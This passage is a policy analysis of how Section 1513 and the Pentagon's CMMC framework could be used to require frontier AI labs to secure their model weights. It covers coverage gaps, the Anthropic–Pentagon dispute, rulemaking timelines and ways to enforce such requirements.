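Section 1513 applies to "covered" technology, defined as an AI system "acquired by the Department of Defense" and "all associated components" involved in developing and deploying it. The text in AGORA lists the weights, the source code, details of the methods and algorithms, the data used in development, and the software for evaluating the system's trustworthiness. A "covered entity" develops, deploys, stores or hosts covered technology under a contract or other agreement with the Pentagon.

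This definition covers a component regardless of its location, so the purchased model's weights are part of the acquired system both in the training cluster and on the servers that the public uses.

| Where | CMMC | Section 1513 |
|---|---|---|
| Government cloud | In scope if it is the lab's own system and handles CUI | Covered |
| Office network | Partly in scope | Covered where it holds weights, code or other components of the purchased model |
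| Purchased model's weights in the training cluster | Out of scope | Apparently covered |
| Successor's weights in the training cluster | Out of scope | Doubtful until the Pentagon buys the model |

A lab's lawyers could argue for a narrower reading, because the framework has to address the security of AI systems "of the Department of Defense" and the cluster belongs to the lab. They could add that the Pentagon acquired the model's answers as a service, not the model itself. They might also point out that the lab trained the model with its own money before signing the contract, so it did not develop the model "under" it.

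The last argument fails if the lab deploys or hosts the model under the contract, since either makes it a covered entity. The others are more serious. But vendors rarely hand over their training data, source code or algorithm details, so the law would have little reason to name them if it covered only what the Pentagon possesses. Congress also tied the level of security to the harm that theft would cause, which is the same whichever copy the thief takes. The broad reading therefore looks stronger. The Pentagon has not yet adopted either reading, and if officials add AI requirements to CMMC without changing its scoping rules, they will have chosen the narrow one by default.

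The law is harder to apply to the successor, because the Pentagon has not acquired it. The law would cover the successor's code, methods and data only to the extent that the lab also used them for the purchased model. The successor might benefit from sharing a protected cluster, but the lab could move it to another. A contract that promised the Pentagon every new model on release might count as acquiring the successor early, though the definition is unclear on this point. Once the Pentagon buys the successor, the law covers its weights, but it does not protect them from theft before then. The unreleased model is probably the best target for a state that wants to catch up.

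The Pentagon could narrow this gap by refusing to buy any model unless the lab showed, from access records, that it had protected the weights since training ended. A lab that hoped to sell a model would then have to protect it from the start, and the Pentagon would need no authority over models it had not bought. This would not help with a model that a lab keeps for its own use, for example to speed up its research.

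The broad reading would also be burdensome for labs. A machine shop can keep its CUI in one small enclave, but a lab serves the same weights from many data centres, and the requirements would apply to all of them. A lab could avoid this by selling the Pentagon a weaker model and keeping its best ones outside the rule, which is the opposite of what the Pentagon wants.

CMMC's scoping method would still be useful if the Pentagon changed what triggers it. Replacing "CUI" with "covered weights" in the five categories gives mostly reasonable results. An assessor would check every server that stores or can decrypt the weights, along with the systems that control logins to those servers or update their software. A laptop that receives only the model's answers would be out of scope, like the laptop that shows only the enclave's screen.

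A rule for weights should drop the category of contractor risk managed assets, as CMMC does at Level 3, where it treats such equipment as CUI assets. The category would include a researcher's workstation that could open the weight file but that policy forbids using for that purpose. The assessor would ordinarily just read the security plan for that workstation, and even a limited check must not materially add to the length or cost of the assessment. But the workstation is the obvious route for an insider to take the weights.

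### Purchases that could escape

Some ways of buying AI would avoid one or both rules. CMMC exempts purchases solely of commercial off-the-shelf products, which are sold widely and supplied to the government unmodified. Standard software would fit that description more easily than a hosted service, but a lab could try to claim the exemption for an ordinary product. Section 1513 has no such exemption, and the Pentagon would have to avoid copying CMMC's.

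The Pentagon also buys technology through "other transactions", agreements that Congress exempts from most of the ordinary purchasing rules. OpenAI's 2025 award took this form. DFARS clauses do not apply to these agreements automatically. Section 1513 covers them, since it refers to a "contract or other agreement", but officials would have to write the security terms into each one or issue a separate policy.

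Resellers are a bigger problem. If the Pentagon uses a lab's model only through a cloud company, the cloud company has the agreement and is the covered entity, and the lab may have no agreement with the Pentagon. The weights would then be covered technology, but the lab, which holds the original copy, would have no duty to protect them. CMMC passes its requirements down to subcontractors that handle government information, and the AI rule would need a similar clause for suppliers that hold the weights.

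Models with public weights need the least attention. Nvidia, one of the eight companies in the May agreements, publishes the weights of many of its models. For those models, the requirements need to cover only tampering, such as a hidden change to the copy that the military runs.

### What the contracts are worth to a lab

In 2025 the Pentagon awarded frontier AI contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each contract is capped at $200 million, so the companies could receive much less.

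Even the full $200 million is now small beside what the labs earn. When Anthropic won its contract in July 2025, press reports put its revenue at around $4 billion a year, so the ceiling was about 5% of a year's revenue. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). At that rate, the ceiling is about 0.3% of a year's revenue.

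The contract is also small compared with Anthropic's spending. In the same quarter, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million and spent about $5 billion on short-term computing, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. If a security rule cost Anthropic 1% of its revenue, it would lose $170 million a quarter, which would exceed the value of the whole contract in a little over three months. Google is much larger, since its parent company was already taking in more than $100 billion a quarter in 2025.

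The contract alone therefore gives the Pentagon very little financial leverage over a large lab. It would have more over a young company such as Reflection, another of the eight, for which military work could be a large share of early sales and a useful endorsement. But the labs with the most dangerous weights generally need the money least. If losing the contract were the only penalty for breaking a rule, these labs would accept the rule only if complying cost them little enough, or if they wanted the work for other reasons, such as influence or a belief in supporting the military.

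### What Anthropic and the Pentagon gave up

The Pentagon and Anthropic clashed in February 2026 over how the military could use Anthropic's models, not over the security of the weights. Anthropic refused to allow the models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted those restrictions removed, and months of negotiation failed.

The Pentagon then issued Anthropic an ultimatum. One of the powers at issue was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private companies' production for national defence (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*).

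In a social media post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and formally did so in March under two laws. His announcement went further than such a designation requires. Taken literally, it would have forced Nvidia, which sells to the military, to stop selling Anthropic the chips it depends on, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026).

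In response to Hegseth's announcement, Anthropic wrote that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position on the two uses. It said Hegseth could legally restrict only the use of its Claude models within Pentagon contracts. It also offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost, so money was evidently not its reason for refusing.

The courts have split over the designations. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one designation, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

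An appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one on 25 September. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that an AI model with too many restrictions might shut down during an operation, and it rejected the retaliation claim (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

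Anthropic kept both restrictions even though it gave up a contract worth up to $200 million and then, by its own account in the lawsuit, lost billions of dollars in business. If that account is right, the designation cost it at least ten times the contract's maximum value, and most of the pressure the Pentagon could apply came from its power to scare off other customers. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's filing for its stock market listing lists the Pentagon among the risks to investors.

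The Pentagon dropped one of the four frontier AI companies it had signed in 2025. About two months later, it had agreements with eight other companies that allow the military any "lawful operational use" of their models.

A weight-security rule would probably provoke less resistance than the Pentagon's demands did. Anthropic was defending limits it regarded as matters of principle, whereas it and other labs already say they want to protect their weights. A lab would be embarrassed to leave over a requirement close to its own published promises. Its objections would be about cost, delay and who gets to see inside the lab, which the two sides can bargain over. The dispute is better evidence that money alone will not make a large lab accept terms it strongly dislikes than that a lab would refuse a weight-security rule.

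It may also have made labs warier of inspection. A lab that lets Pentagon assessors into its training cluster has to trust that they will judge only its security. Judge Lin's finding of retaliation gives labs a reason to doubt that, although the appeals court saw it differently. Basumallik and colleagues, writing about the Pentagon's guidelines for buying AI, urge Congress to make sure it applies standards to developers "uniformly and transparently, not reactively". That would matter even more for an assessment that could make a lab ineligible for contracts. Written requirements, a right of appeal and the same test for every lab would help, and CMMC has versions of all three.

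The Pentagon's bargaining position is weaker than it was in February. Under President Trump's June memorandum, it had until 3 October to speed up its buying of the most advanced models. It could do without Anthropic because others were ready to replace it. If several labs refused the same security condition, the Pentagon would have to relax the condition or fail to meet the memorandum's requirement. Faster purchasing would help weight security in one way, by bringing a successor model under section 1513 sooner after its release. The section would still not cover the model for the months between its training and its sale.

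## Could such a rule arrive in time and survive?

### Where the six years went

The Pentagon announced CMMC in 2019 and first made it a condition of contracts in November 2025. NIST had already written the 110 requirements, so most of that time went into turning them into enforceable rules.

| Stage | Length | Would it recur for AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing version 1.0 | Under a year | Yes, and it would probably take longer, because there is no government standard for weights |
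| Preparing the interim rule and putting it into effect | 10 months | Only if the Pentagon uses an interim rule again |
| The new administration's review and version 2.0 | 12 months | Likely if the rule is unfinished in January 2029 |
| Drafting the programme rule | 25 months | Yes |
| Taking comments and issuing the final programme rule | 10 months | Yes |
| Finishing the contract rule and putting it into effect | 13 months | Partly avoidable |

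The longest stage came after the Pentagon announced the design of version 2.0. Officials still had to write the legal text, estimate its costs and clear it within the government. For a rule on model weights, they would start at an earlier stage because they would also have to decide what labs must do.

Writing two rules delayed CMMC by up to 11 months. The Pentagon proposed the contract rule almost eight months after the programme rule and finished it 11 months after finishing the programme rule, though it could have worked on both at once. Adding AI requirements to CMMC would also take two rules, because the Pentagon said in the 2024 rule that it would update the programme through rulemaking (Federal Register), and the DFARS clause would have to change as well. A separate DFARS clause for weights might need only one rule, but it would less closely follow Congress's instruction to extend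 existing frameworks.

It is hard to tell how much the change of administration contributed to the 2021 rewrite. New officials began their review two months after taking office, but hundreds of companies had already complained about the interim rule, and any administration would have had to answer them. Elections don't explain the 2026 suspension, because the same administration had issued the final contract rule ten months before it halted outside assessments.

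Rules that implement a defence authorization law can take two to four years or longer, according to Greenberg Traurig's *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. A rule under section 1513 could therefore arrive between the end of 2027 and the end of 2029, or later. CMMC's record suggests the later end. Its rules took about 22 months from first proposal to taking effect. At that pace, the Pentagon would have to propose an AI rule by about March 2027 to have it in force before the next president takes office. If officials started drafting now and took as long as they did over the CMMC programme rule, they would publish the proposal in January 2029, the month of the inauguration, and the rule would take effect near the end of 2030.

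### A standard fixed in 2020

CMMC assessors check contractors against text that NIST last updated in January 2021 and published in February 2020, a few months before OpenAI released GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Level 3 uses a NIST text from February 2021, and a newer version of that text adds a central inventory of system components, according to *Updates to NIST Cybersecurity Guidance May Impact Government Contractors*.

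The Pentagon used to require contractors to follow whichever version of SP 800-171 was in effect when it issued the solicitation, so Revision 3 would have applied to new contracts automatically. On 2 May 2024, 12 days before NIST published Revision 3, the Pentagon told its contracting officers to use a clause that named Revision 2 instead, saying that industry needed time for a more deliberate transition. Lockheed Martin welcomed the decision in *Cyber DFARS, NIST SP 800-171 DOD Class Deviation* (2024) and called the move to Revision 3 "a significant undertaking".

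The Pentagon also disliked part of Revision 3, which has 97 requirements instead of 110, according to Holland & Knight (2025). Some of these requirements contain blanks for an agency or company to fill in, like those in SP 800-53. The law firm Wiley, in *Not So Fast, NIST* (2024), quotes the Pentagon's objection that its officials could not fill in the blanks for some 100,000 contracts a year and did not know enough about each company's systems to do so. By May 2025 the Pentagon had avoided this problem by setting its own values for the whole department.

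For ordinary contractors, the freeze does limited harm, because a company without multifactor authentication has a problem under either version. AI changes faster. In the two weeks after the CMMC clause took effect in November 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each released a new leading model, and Anthropic reported that a Chinese state group had used its Claude model to carry out 80% to 90% of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated late that year that the length of hacking tasks models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. At that rate, the tasks would become about seven times longer in the 22 months CMMC's rules took to go from proposal to effect. Davies told her September audience that security has to move at "the pace of the threat" (DefenseScoop), which a rulemaking on CMMC's schedule could not do.

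Some requirements would stay useful much longer than others. Requiring two people to approve any copy of the weights would make as much sense in 2030 as it does now, but a numerical cap on outbound data would protect less as compression improved and a thief needed to take less data. If the useful size of a stolen model halved while the rule was being written, the cap would be twice as generous as intended.

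The Pentagon could put the lasting duties in the regulation, leave the numbers blank, and set them in a schedule that it revises every year. Its objection to NIST's blanks would mostly no longer apply, because it would fill them in for perhaps 15 companies rather than 100,000 contracts, and government assessors would know those companies' systems. But the labs could reasonably complain that whoever controls the schedule could make the rule much more expensive, or almost meaningless, without consulting anyone.

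### Quicker ways to bind a lab

An interim rule is the quickest way to change the DFARS itself. In 2020 the Pentagon cited "urgent and compelling circumstances" to issue an interim rule without first asking for comments, according to *Not Just CMMC* (2020), and the rule took effect 60 days after publication. Comments were due the day the rule took effect, according to SmallGovCon's *DoD CMMC Requirements Begin Rollout November 30* (2020).

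That rule had full legal force but did not last long. Cooley's *DoD's New Cybersecurity Rules Take Effect November 30* (2020) advised contractors to assume that the Pentagon would make the rule final without changes. A year later the Pentagon replaced version 1.0. No company had yet had to meet it, partly because the rule allowed CMMC into a contract before October 2025 only with approval from the under secretary's office (Sheppard Mullin, 2020).

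Two less ambitious parts of the interim rule lasted. Contractors still post their own scores, and the Pentagon still sends government assessors to some of them. Companies had less to object to in these parts because both checked a standard that was already in contracts. The outside certificates and new practices were unfamiliar and expensive, and the Pentagon heard the objections only after it had committed itself. Requirements for weights would be at least as unfamiliar. Skipping the comment period would be risky because that is when a lab would explain that a proposed cap would shut down its service. The Pentagon would also find it harder to claim urgency after waiting a year or more to act on section 1513, unless someone stole a model in the meantime.

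Interim rules can last when Congress has settled the main question. In the 2019 defence law, Congress effectively banned the government from using equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, as Basumallik and colleagues note. The law set the ban's starting dates, and agencies used interim rules to put it into contracts. The ban has outlasted two changes of administration.

A class deviation is even faster. It is an instruction to contracting officers to depart from the standard rules in a whole category of contracts. The Pentagon used one to freeze the NIST standard in 2024, and it took effect the same day, with no public comment and no expiry date. But that deviation kept an existing requirement in place, which large contractors wanted. Federal purchasing law generally requires public comment on policies that impose significant costs on contractors, so a lab could more easily challenge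 a deviation that made it rebuild its data centres. The Pentagon could also withdraw such a deviation as quickly as it had issued it.

The Pentagon could instead negotiate security terms into each lab's contract. This requires no rule, but the lab must consent, even to changes in existing agreements. Under the 2024 programme rule, the Pentagon could likewise add CMMC to older contracts only by negotiation. Negotiating is practical with a dozen companies, though it would be hopeless with 76,598. In 2026 the Pentagon got eight companies to accept the same "lawful operational use" term about two months after it broke with Anthropic. Negotiated security terms would be as binding as the rest of the contract, but they would expire with it. The public might never see them, and some labs could get softer terms than others.

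The last route is to cite an outside standard and let the contractor's duties change whenever the standard does, as the old DFARS clause did. Wiley's lawyers had long doubted that this was lawful, because it lets an outside body change a contractor's legal duties without the agency seeking comment on the new text, and because federal rules normally require a regulation to cite a particular edition of an outside document. Section 802 of the 2026 defence law now requires each document cited in a Pentagon contract to be marked with the version that applies. Without that note, the version in effect at the time of the solicitation applies, according to Greenberg Traurig. New contracts could therefore adopt a newer standard while older ones kept theirs. The Pentagon would still have to trust the body that writes the standard, and in 2024 it did not trust NIST enough to accept Revision 3 on NIST's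 timetable.

For frontier labs, individual contracts are probably the best place to start, because they are quick and binding, and the Pentagon would learn which terms work before writing a permanent rule. The Pentagon would still need the rule, since otherwise the terms would be open to negotiation again at every renewal.

### Many small firms or a few large ones

Officials can also use the quick methods to stop a rule. The Pentagon took years to make the CMMC rules and a day to suspend outside assessments (Troutman Pepper Locke, *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day*, 2026). NCMBC's *CMMC Updates* (2026), from a North Carolina body that helps companies win military work, notes that the Pentagon published nothing in the Federal Register when it did so. It describes the rules as still in force "exactly as written" and the suspension as a decision not to use a discretion they allow. McLaughlin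 and Rishikof doubt that the Pentagon's discretion extends that far. Whether or not it does, officials could act in a day because neither Congress nor the regulation had clearly barred them from doing so.

CMMC has tended to weaken when many affected companies organised against it. Companies without CUI won relief in 2021, and IT service providers did in 2024. In 2026 the Small Business Administration sided with small companies, and the Pentagon declared CMMC "structurally incompatible" with its need to expand the defence industry quickly, according to Faegre Drinker's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Third-Party Audit Requirements* (2026). The Pentagon's meetings around the country on reform then drew more than 3,000 people.

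About 100 assessment firms and some 2,000 certified companies had an interest in defending the programme. A company that has paid for a certificate has good reason to want its competitors to pay too, so each year of delay also kept down the number of companies with that interest.

The few frontier labs would be easier to hold to a rule than defense contractors in several ways. None could claim that an assessor's fee would drive it out of business, no federal agency has the job of defending their interests, and all have said publicly that they want to protect their weights. A lab that already had strong security would gain from a rule that made its rivals spend as much on it.

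But small groups are often better at getting what they want. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that a few companies with a lot at stake will organise more readily than thousands with a little each. Labs can speak directly to the White House, and the Pentagon wants their models soon. The labs' engineers also know more about protecting weights than most of the officials who would write the rule. CMMC's small suppliers overcame the disadvantage of being so numerous partly because trade associations and the SBA spoke for them, which the labs would hardly need.

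Exceptions would also matter more than they do under CMMC. The Pentagon loses very little protection if it waives a requirement for one machine shop among 76,598 companies, but if it waives weight security for one of ten developers, a foreign state can steal that developer's model and ignore the other nine. The fight with Anthropic also raises the danger that an administration might be strict with a lab it dislikes and lenient with one it favours.

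A rule for labs would therefore probably be less likely than CMMC to be openly suspended, but more likely to be quietly weakened through waivers and generous numbers. Congress already has a partial remedy for waivers. Under section 1061 of the 2026 defence law, the Pentagon must tell the defence committees within 30 days of waiving its policy on autonomous weapons, and say why and for how long. The notice must be unclassified but can have a classified annex. Basumallik and colleagues would also require an update whenever a waiver runs past its expected end. The same duty would suit weight security, where Congress would need to know about even one exception.

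### Building on a suspended programme

While the suspension lasts, officials cannot require Level 3, the natural foundation for a tier aimed at state attackers. A framework in which each lab assessed its own security could still meet the wording of section 1513.

The suspension may be short. CSIS expects CMMC to happen "in one form or another", and the task force proposed reforms in October. But section 1513 does not mention outside assessors, so the Pentagon would have as much discretion over whether labs are inspected as it had with CMMC. Congress could remove that discretion by writing the inspection and a starting date into the next defence law, as it did with the Huawei ban.

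The Pentagon could also build on government-led assessments, the part of CMMC that has survived every revision. The 2020 interim rule let the Pentagon send its own assessors and required contractors to give them full access to facilities, systems and staff. DIBCAC had assessed 357 organisations by October 2024, including the major prime contractors, and the July memoranda left room for government-led assessments to continue. A new clause would have to extend that access to the systems that hold weights, but the Pentagon would not have to revive private certification first.
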